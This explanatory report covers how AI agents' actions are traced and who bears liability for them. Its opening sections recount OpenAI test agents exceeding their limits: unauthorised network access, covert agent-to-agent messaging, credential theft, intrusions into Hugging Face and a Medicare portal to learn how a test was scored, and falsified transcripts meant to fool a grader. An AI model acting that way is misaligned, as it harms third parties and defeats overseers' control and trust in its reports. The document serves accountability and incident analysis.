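### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that there had been cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity in the company's research environment. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, and no one acted. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to replace the server the agents had been misusing. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

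| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Links an alert to its evaluation and lets the run continue |
| 9 to 13 July | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access on 13 July | Does not connect its agents with Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, culprit unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about activity in its own systems |
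| 20 July | Replies that it has already revoked two of the credentials | Asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials, and recognises its agents |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The alert on 19 July concerned other things the agents had done inside OpenAI's own systems and was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI says those actions did not contribute to the intrusion. If the agents had not taken them, OpenAI might have needed much longer to recognise the agents.

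While investigating that alert, responders found credentials for Hugging Face's systems among files that the agents had left in an account on an outside storage service. The responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder that Hugging Face was investigating had used them.

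Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Two unrelated intruders could conceivably have stolen the same credentials, but it is very unlikely that they would also have used the same storage account and that one of them would have left traces of an OpenAI server.

The companies might have made this match up to three days sooner if they had exchanged technical details when they first made contact on 17 July (Willison gives the 16th). At that point, OpenAI was asking only whether its own data was safe. The published accounts don't explain when Hugging Face found the server's name or whether the name pointed clearly to OpenAI.

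Their timelines still differ on when the agents first had full administrator rights in the outside sandbox. Dubach, working from Hugging Face's report, puts the first recovered command with those rights at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI gives 11:34 for the first such access it has confirmed. OpenAI may have applied a stricter test, or its records may be missing the earlier activity.

For several weeks, Hugging Face, the victim, had published far more than OpenAI, the operator. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI's update did tell the public about other victims. In its running statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the company acknowledged that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying the services' owners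 directly.

OpenAI's August report describes an even earlier case, from 26 May, in which agents in a separate research run used Hugging Face users' accounts to create a repository there. If Hugging Face had checked its log that day, it would have found those users' names, just as Alice's hotel found hers. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a connection with the July intrusion.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate doesn't cover how staff would have responded to the alert. On 27 June, staff had received an alert, traced it correctly and decided to let the agents continue.

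### Which of the 1,200 agents did it?

Even after investigators knew that OpenAI had run the agents, they still had to work out which agents had done what. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

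OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The review is therefore good independent evidence about the agents, but it can't explain why OpenAI took until 20 July to recognise them.

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. They can't rule out a small contribution from other models.

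Individual agents were harder to track. On the board, they used names they had made up. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its assigned task. A later agent with the same task also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE and became the main coordinator. When other agents' messages mentioned "PHASEONE", the investigators first thought it meant a stage of a joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it usually meant the coordinator.

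The coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. But the coordinator doesn't seem to have started the move against Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, that began on 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 sent a message suggesting that a dataset on the site might be useful. Another agent acted on the suggestion on 10 July, and hundreds eventually joined in. An investigator could reasonably blame the agent that had the idea, the one that acted on it first, or the one that organised much of the work.

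Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, more than any person could have read in time, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although it was one of the models under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying but aren't confident that they would have.

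About 7% of the agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them.

The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI and Hugging Face both thought the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face had already softened its account on 30 July, and now says only that the names and files of the five customer datasets the agents accessed suggest a connection with the tests. None of these companies or researchers disputes that the agents accessed the datasets, so in this case the agents' actions were easier to establish than their motives.

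### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (Australian documents give 19 June, because it was already early morning there.) OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The company knew about the access before the victim did.

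Nobody seems to have noticed the Medicare access at the time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records for other cases of its models misbehaving. The review covered billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August.

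OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about the incident on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said the gap of about four weeks was due to the need to validate and investigate the facts. Its email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal had the weakness OpenAI had described, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

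The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The mailbox added a day and a half to a delay of twelve weeks. Most of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI took eight weeks to find the access in its own records and another four to tell anyone.

OpenAI had identified the model responsible in its email, so Services Australia didn't have to trace the activity, but it had to decide how much of the email to believe. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. The agency's testers confirmed that the weakness was real, which made OpenAI's account more plausible but didn't prove who had used the weakness. The agency's security team did a more useful check by searching its logs for activity that OpenAI hadn't mentioned, although the search could find only what the portal had recorded.

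Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's records also showed its models might have interacted with three other Australian government sites. The deputy prime minister later said that these visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information, so the sites' operators would have had no reason to check whether an agent made them.

### From act to attribution

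| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July, after preparations from 9 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| When OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Time from first act to attribution | 11 days | Up to 55 days |
| Time until OpenAI told the victim | 11 days | 84 days |
| Who held the decisive records | Both: OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face knew which ones it had revoked | OpenAI, in the records of its test runs |
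| Who told whom | OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help, and the reply revealed the connection | OpenAI emailed Services Australia |

Attribution was much faster in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had noticed the intrusion and announced it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the announcement plausibly explains the difference, because it gave OpenAI something to compare with its own findings. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to search an enormous archive without knowing what was in it.

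Both attributions also depended on OpenAI coming forward, because neither victim identified the company on its own. OpenAI had detailed records of its test runs and chose to disclose what it found. A criminal running similar agents would be unlikely to help, and Hugging Face might still not know who was behind the 17,600 actions. The two cases are not a fair sample either, because the table includes only agents that were successfully traced.

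There is much less evidence about other developers' tests. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the regional Ukrainian news site bzh.life, mentions in passing that Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. We can't learn from this brief, second-hand report who traced the access or how long it took.

### Which anchors would have helped?

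OpenAI signs every web request from ChatGPT Agent. If it had done the same for its test agents, the portal's log would have identified OpenAI on the day of the access, provided the Medicare agent's requests went straight from OpenAI to the portal. Services Australia could then have contacted OpenAI in June, but the agency apparently had no reason to check the log until September.

A signature would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents sent their commands through someone else's sandbox, which had no OpenAI key to sign with. Agents that leave a test environment by an unintended route may also bypass the software that attaches signatures, so a website can't assume that an unsigned request comes from a person.

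Separate identifiers would have been more useful within OpenAI, where many agents shared one credential for an internal software server. OpenAI couldn't tell from the credential which agent had done what, although it had designed the controls on this research environment partly to prevent "insufficient attribution" of its models' network activity. It removed the shared credential from new research runs in early July, after the agents had misused the server.

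A delegation chain could have linked each agent to the employee who started its evaluation and to the limits of the test, making it easier to show that the agents had exceeded their authority. The chain would not have reached Hugging Face, because the agents were using other people's accounts and had no reason to present a chain that ended at OpenAI. A website could treat a missing chain as grounds to refuse a request, but only if it required one from everybody.

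Countersigned handoffs and certificates protect companies that agree to do business with an agent, as the employer and the travel company do in Alice's case. They would not have helped the two victims, Hugging Face and Services Australia, because neither had made such an agreement.

Keeping records for long enough made the biggest difference to tracing in Australia. If OpenAI had deleted the records of its June tests after 30 days, they would have been gone before it recognised its agents in the Hugging Face intrusion and began looking for similar cases.

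OpenAI's preservation of evidence in the other case is harder to judge. The company told Wijk and colleagues that moving to a new server on 6 July had erased the agents' earlier messages, but its technical report says it preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may have survived there. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the move and had to take OpenAI's word that they were missing nothing critical.

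A quick way for the two companies to compare evidence might have helped Hugging Face most. They could have exchanged hashes of the stolen credentials on 17 July, and a match would have revealed the connection without either company disclosing a credential. Dubach recommends that anyone who runs such an evaluation have a tested way to contact affected third parties and record the model's actions and network events on one clock. OpenAI says its new response plan will settle in advance who decides how to notify the organisations its agents affect. The email to the Australian mailbox suggests that these inexpensive procedural anchors were missing.

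### Surveys, scans and the AI Agent Index

These incidents don't show how often companies lose track of their agents. The survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata is better evidence. In it, 28% of organisations said they could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. But the organisations were assessing themselves, and Strata sells identity software, so it benefits if companies think they have a tracing problem.

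The survey also measures only whether a company can find the person behind its own agent, while a victim in cases like these needs to find the company behind someone else's. OpenAI traced the June activity to one of its own evaluations, so it might well have counted itself among the 28%. Hugging Face could have had perfect records of its own agents and still not have known whose agents had broken in.

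Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, which are evidence about software rather than organisations. Each finding is a possible weakness in the code. It doesn't show that anyone has exploited the weakness or that an investigator has failed to trace an agent because of it. The scan used the researchers' own tools, and six projects are too few to represent the field, but it suggests that many of the systems that would have to produce trustworthy records have basic security problems.

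*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented practice of disclosure by default for 21 of its 30 agents. It covers only products that people can use, so it leaves out agents that a developer runs only in its own tests. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, signs its requests, but the published accounts of the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents don't mention a signature from the OpenAI agents involved. A developer can score well on identification for the agent it sells even if websites can't recognise the ones it is testing.

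## What does the law require, and does a trace settle who is liable?

OpenAI chose to keep the records used to solve the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, and to share what it found. A law could require both. Few laws yet do so for an ordinary agent such as Alice's, and even a perfect trace would not settle who has to pay for the hotel.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it.

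Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and that let the provider and the deployer monitor the system. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or outside copies. A log that omits a manager's approval, or that an administrator can edit, might therefore satisfy Article 12, although the Act's article on cybersecurity could require some protection for the log.

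*Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers. Logs kept for only six months may be gone by the time of a lawsuit, because people can often bring contract claims years after the event.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

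A system already on the market by then generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, as do later units of the same type and model. This rule is generous for agents because their prompts and tools change often, and somebody has to decide which of the many small changes are "significant".

The July regulation also lets the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, order operators under its direct supervision to keep the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. Such an order could preserve logs for longer than six months if it arrives before someone deletes them.

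Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to promptly notify national authorities of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation until it has informed the authorities. A deployer tells the provider first, and takes over the reporting duties if it can't reach the provider.

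The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents* gives August 2026 as the starting date, but it predates the postponement. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see how anyone could be required to report sooner. The reporting duty also covers only "serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so two extra nights in Lisbon wouldn't qualify.

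### Is an office agent high-risk?

An agent that only books travel probably doesn't fall under the sensitive uses that PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The Act's employment category covers systems for recruiting people, evaluating them, or making decisions such as promotion and dismissal, not every agent used at work.

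The answer could change even if the trip agent itself does not. Suppose Alice's employer starts sending the agent's records of overspending to another AI system, which scores staff for promotion. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines treat such a combination as a single system. The trip agent would then be part of a high-risk system, and the logging rules would cover it.

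A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which regulators determine from the provider's contracts, instructions and advertising. Foreseeable misuse isn't by itself part of that purpose, but a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. A company that advertises "an assistant for any office task" may therefore need to state that customers must not use it to screen job applicants. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but SRD Rechtsanwälte considers them the best available indication of how authorities will act.

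One duty already applies to ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. If Alice's agent phones the hotel, the receptionist should learn that she is talking to software, but the article doesn't require the agent to name its operator.

### Duties and guidance elsewhere

No general federal law in the United States requires companies to log what their agents do. The main federal project on tracing agents is the one that Booth and colleagues proposed in February 2026. They ask industry about non-repudiation and how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They plan to produce a practice guide with examples built from commercial products. The project starts with agents inside enterprises, so it wouldn't initially help Alice's hotel.

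The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in much of the page's text.) A project to demonstrate the methods is still being planned.

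On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. But Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, and Biometric Update reports that California law also imposes binding duties on them. An audit might improve the model behind copy 31, but it wouldn't require the travel company to keep a log of Alice's booking.

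Chinese law divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones, and the legal force of China's standard on connecting agents depends on which kind it is. A recommended standard normally binds a company only if another rule or a contract adopts it. According to Biometric Update, the standard would let enterprises plug into standardised agent components. That sounds more like a recommended standard, but Biometric Update's report doesn't give its status.

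Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to make humans meaningfully accountable for them. The framework is voluntary, but organisations still have to obey Singapore's laws.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | Does it cover Alice's trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: logs and incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Probably not |
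| EU AI Act: telling people they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | Only if an agent talks to someone |
| NIST project | No | Enterprises | Only steps inside one company |
| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | At most, the model's developer |
| Illinois audit law | Yes | AI developers | At most, the model's developer |
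| Chinese standard on connecting agents | Depends on its category | Companies connecting agents in China | No |
| Singapore framework | No | Organisations deploying agents | No |

### How a log becomes evidence

A company with no duty to keep logs may still want them for a lawsuit. Suppose the travel company is American, the dispute reaches a US federal court, and Alice's employer wants to use its log to show that the trip agent asked for two nights.

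The employer has to authenticate the log, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the employer claims. Companies used to need a witness for this. Since December 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have let them use a written certificate from a qualified person instead. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, usually with a comparison of hashes:

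1. A technician copies the log from the employer's server.
2. She computes the hash of the original and the hash of the copy.
3. If the hashes match, she signs a certificate that describes what she did.
4. The employer gives the travel company written notice before the trial, with a chance to inspect the log and the certificate.

Matching hashes show only that the copy is identical to the file on the server that day. To rule out an earlier change, the employer would still need evidence from the time of the booking, such as a countersigned handoff.

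The travel company can accept that the log is authentic and still dispute what it proves. The official notes to Rule 902(13) give the example of a web page containing a defamatory statement. A certificate may prove that the page is genuine, but the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. Likewise, a certificate for a spreadsheet shows that it came from a particular computer, and the other side can still call its figures unreliable. In Alice's case, the travel company might argue that the employer's clock was wrong or that the employer's software left out a later message asking for four nights.

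Another possible objection is hearsay, the rule that limits the use of statements made outside court. The federal rule concerns statements by people, so many courts don't apply it to entries a machine creates automatically. If an employee typed a note into the log, the employer would need an exception, such as the one for regular business records. A judge can refuse that exception if the circumstances suggest the record isn't trustworthy.

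An agent's own explanation doesn't fit these categories well. "I chose this hotel because it is close to the conference" reads like testimony, but nobody can cross-examine copy 31. A similar problem arises if the employer offers a classifier's conclusion that copy 31 was probably responsible. Draft Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability tests for expert witnesses.

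Courts can also respond to missing logs. Once a company should expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them and nothing can replace them, a judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company. A company that routinely deletes logs after 30 days would probably face no penalty if it had no reason to expect Alice's complaint. Her employer should therefore ask the travel company to preserve its records as soon as she finds the charge.

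### Every link is known, and the hotel is still wrong

Suppose everyone accepts the trace. Alice asked for two nights at no more than 200 euros each, and the trip agent passed this on correctly in a handoff that both companies signed. Copy 31 misread the request and ordered four nights at 340 euros a night. The hotel confirmed the order it received and wants 1,360 euros, 960 more than Alice's budget. The law differs between countries, but the main claims are similar in many.

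| Who might pay | Argument for making them pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | She let agents book a hotel in her name | The order went beyond what she had allowed |
| Her employer, the trip agent's deployer | It ran the trip agent and chose the travel company | The trip agent passed on the right request |
| The travel company, the booking agent's deployer | It accepted a request for two nights and ordered four | Its terms may limit what it owes |
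| The model's developer | Its model misread a clear instruction | It probably has no contract with Alice, and she has lost only money |

**Agency.** Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. But the travel company can be one, and it may have acted for Alice or her employer. It had actual authority to spend 400 euros. The hotel might still hold Alice to the larger order if her conduct reasonably led the hotel to believe she had authorised it. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

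This point could depend on the design of the delegation token. If the hotel received a token that included the 400-euro limit, it could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that 1,360 euros was allowed. It would have a better argument if the token contained only "hotel:reserve". If Alice isn't bound, the hotel may be able to claim against the travel company instead, because someone who contracts on another's behalf normally implicitly promises that they have authority to do so.

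**Contract.** Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did, so none of the companies can get out of a contract merely because no human typed the order. The employer's simplest claim is therefore that the travel company agreed to book two nights within a price limit and didn't do so. The employer generally wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But the travel company's terms might limit its liability to its booking fee, in which case the employer could win and recover only a few euros.

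In a **negligence** claim, the claimant has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The trace shows what copy 31 did, but not whether the travel company had tested it adequately or should have added a simple price check. The model's developer could argue that it had warned customers about such errors and that the travel company should have caught this one. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

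There are exceptions for some financial losses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website's chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger didn't need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong information, because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

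Under product liability law, a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly applies to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the money lost when an agent books an overpriced hotel. If a defective agent ignored Alice's allergy when ordering her a meal and she became ill, she could have a much stronger claim against the developer.

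Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The travel company therefore couldn't defend itself there by saying that copy 31 had decided on four nights by itself. It could still argue that its conduct hadn't caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law doesn't determine which of the companies should pay.

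On these facts, it seems the travel company should pay the 960 euros, because its own system made the error after receiving the correct limits. This result depends partly on the trace, since the employer would more likely have to pay if the trip agent had garbled the request. It also depends on the token, the contract and the kind of loss, which tracing copy 31 more precisely would not change.

### Can companies settle responsibility beforehand?

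Companies can avoid much of this argument by assigning responsibility in advance, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. European law already does so for package holidays. Under the Package Travel Directive, a business that agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors made during booking, unless the traveller or unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances caused them. A hotel booked on its own isn't a package, and the directive also excludes trips under a general business-travel agreement. Alice's employer would therefore need a similar clause in its own contract.

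A legislator could go further and impose strict liability on whoever deploys an agent. The travel company would pay for copy 31's error however carefully it had tested the software. Alice would avoid an argument about testing standards that she is badly placed to win, and the company could spread the cost through its prices or insurance. Someone would still have to show that the error arose in the booking agent. A flaw in a rented model might also ruin a small travel company, unless the company could recover the money from the developer.

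Strict liability could also weaken the incentive to keep good records, because a company can't avoid paying by using its log to prove it was careful. The Product Liability Directive deals with this by letting a court presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A similar presumption for booking errors would give the travel company a reason to keep its logs.

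Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, require stricter "liability firebreaks" than reversible ones, such as a draft. In a chain of agents, a contract could create a firebreak by requiring the travel company, before it orders a non-refundable room, either to accept full responsibility for whatever its agent and any later agents do or to stop and ask Alice.

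The firebreak suits long chains, where Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to pass on slightly wrong instructions without questioning them. It would also limit delays, because a room that Alice could cancel for free wouldn't need the same check. But a promise to accept full responsibility is worth little from a company with no money, so the contract might also have to require insurance. If the company always chose to ask instead of accepting responsibility, the firebreak would become another approval prompt.

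### The Legal Context Protocol

In a dispute, the parties need to know which terms applied and where to take their complaint. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that people doing business leave messages, drafts and signed contracts, while the record of a deal between agents may be partial, inconsistent or missing. The association, which administers private dispute proceedings, launched the protocol in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. The protocol's backers include Google and IBM.

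A hotel would adopt the protocol by publishing one small file at a fixed address on its website. Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file has one required field and points to the hotel's legal terms. The hotel can also list its method for resolving disputes, the jurisdiction and a contact. The booking agent could retrieve the dispute clause and check its hash against the published identifier. If the agent kept the identifier with its record of the order, the hotel couldn't later replace the clause without revealing the change.

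A March 2026 draft called Agent Legal Context would let sellers resolve small disputes automatically, with $1,000 as an example threshold. The draft would require a human-run process to be available for larger disputes and for small ones that the automatic process failed to settle.

The protocol would help Alice in a narrow but useful way, by preventing disputes over which cancellation terms the hotel had published. It wouldn't settle whether the travel company or her employer should pay for copy 31's error, or whether terms that an agent downloaded bind Alice at all. The seller also writes the terms and sets the threshold, so a hotel could design an automatic process that favours hotels. The association has an interest too, since it may earn fees from disputes the protocol sends to it.

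### A name without control

Suppose Alice's employer names its travel manager as the person responsible for the trip agent. Any trace that reaches the employer then ends with the manager's name. If she can't change the software and sees only the hotel and the date when she approves orders, she may be blamed for an error she had no real chance to prevent.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In one much-discussed case, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she hadn't designed the software, which didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from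 a crosswalk.

Approval prompts can put office workers in a similar position. A travel manager who receives 240 requests in an eight-hour day has at most two minutes for each. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who see too many prompts start to click "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability the prompts were supposed to provide. If the agent runs under Alice's own account, which the post also warns against, she could take the blame.

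Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, so the company usually pays the damages. This protects the travel manager's savings, but not her job or reputation, and it didn't protect the Uber driver from prosecution.

A better reply is to give the named person power that matches her responsibility. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could apply the same rule to an ordinary agent by letting the travel manager pause it, asking her to approve only unusual or irreversible orders, and recording exactly what each approval screen displayed. If the screen never showed the four nights, that record would be her best defence.

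The employer should still name someone, because a person needs the authority to stop the agent when a hotel calls at midnight about fifty strange reservations. The employer can give the travel manager that job and state in writing that the company, not the manager, will take responsibility for the agent's errors.

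## Who is left outside these controls, and what do they cost in privacy and openness?

Responsibility anchors identify agents whose operators cooperate. A court can consider making the travel company pay for copy 31's error because it knows that copy 31 is the company's agent. But a fraudster, who has no reason to cooperate, can download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, and use it as a booking agent on a rented server. His agent would have no certificate or delegation token, and he would keep the only log.

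Operators can have innocent reasons for leaving their agents unmarked. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), some avoid identification because they expect websites to block them, want anonymity, or act for ordinary users. An agent on a personal laptop may lack a marker because nobody has issued it one. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that even Google signs only some requests from the agents in its trial. A website can therefore infer very little from a missing signature.

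### Can a hotel turn unmarked agents away?

The usual reply is that relying parties can refuse unmarked agents or restrict what those agents can do. A fraudster could still run an unmarked agent, but few services would deal with it.

This works best when the agent needs something available only from a service that restricts access. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes schemes from Visa and Mastercard that help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. A hotel that uses one could decline a payment from an unmarked agent. But the fraudster's agent could pretend to be a person and type a stolen card number into the ordinary payment form, where it would face only the checks applied to human customers.

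Governments can impose markers on their own agents. McMullen, whose company sells control software for agents, writes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that the United Arab Emirates requires every federal agent to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning. A government portal could also require a credential from every outside agent. That requirement wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, because that agent exploited a weakness instead of requesting access.

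The hotel has more difficulty refusing agents on a public website, because it wants strangers to look at its rooms and has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it. Cloudflare sells a tool, Precursor, that looks for inhuman behaviour such as unnatural cursor movements. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report that Precursor ran 206 million checks in 24 hours, but not how often it was right. They also found that control often passes between a person and an agent during one visit. If Alice chose a room herself and let her agent check out, the hotel would lose a real guest by blocking the agent. Search Engine Journal concludes that rules for agents that don't identify themselves have to depend on what the agents do, and suggests serving those that behave like one person browsing.

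Blocking agents also turns away more customers as more of them use agents. Cloudflare argues that websites could once ask people to switch off an intermediary, but that this won't work once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the company gives no figure for agents' current share of traffic.

Email is harder still, because if the hotel takes bookings by email, it can't demand a marker from every sender without losing guests who write their own messages. Email providers deal with spam partly by acting on complaints about senders. Trusted Agent Delegation, proposed in November 2026 by Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity, would apply the same idea to agents. When a website reported an abusive user, the agent's operator would have to act, so that the website needn't block everyone else,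 according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. But the fraudster operates his own agent, so the complaint would go to him.

### Bought and stolen markers

If websites refused unmarked agents, the fraudster would try to get a marker. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) warn in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that one bot can obtain many credentials if registration is cheap and standards are low. They mention a $100 payment as one possible condition for a credential. That might deter someone who wants ten thousand identities, but not a fraudster who expects to make 1,360 euros from a single false booking.

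He could also steal a marker to make his orders appear to come from an innocent company. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) points out that after the company removes the stolen key from its directory, websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies. Short-lived signatures reduce the smaller risk that someone copies a signed request and sends it again. The protocol recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare, which doesn't check for repeated requests, suggests about a minute.

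### What the airline and the hotel could learn about Alice

Suppose Alice's agent uses the identifier "agent-7731" everywhere. The airline's records show that agent-7731 booked her on a 10 March flight to Lisbon, the hotel's show where she slept, and her employer's show who she met. If the agent also books her a medical appointment, the clinic's records contain the same identifier. Anyone who obtained several of these databases could use the identifier to link her records, even if none of them contained her name.

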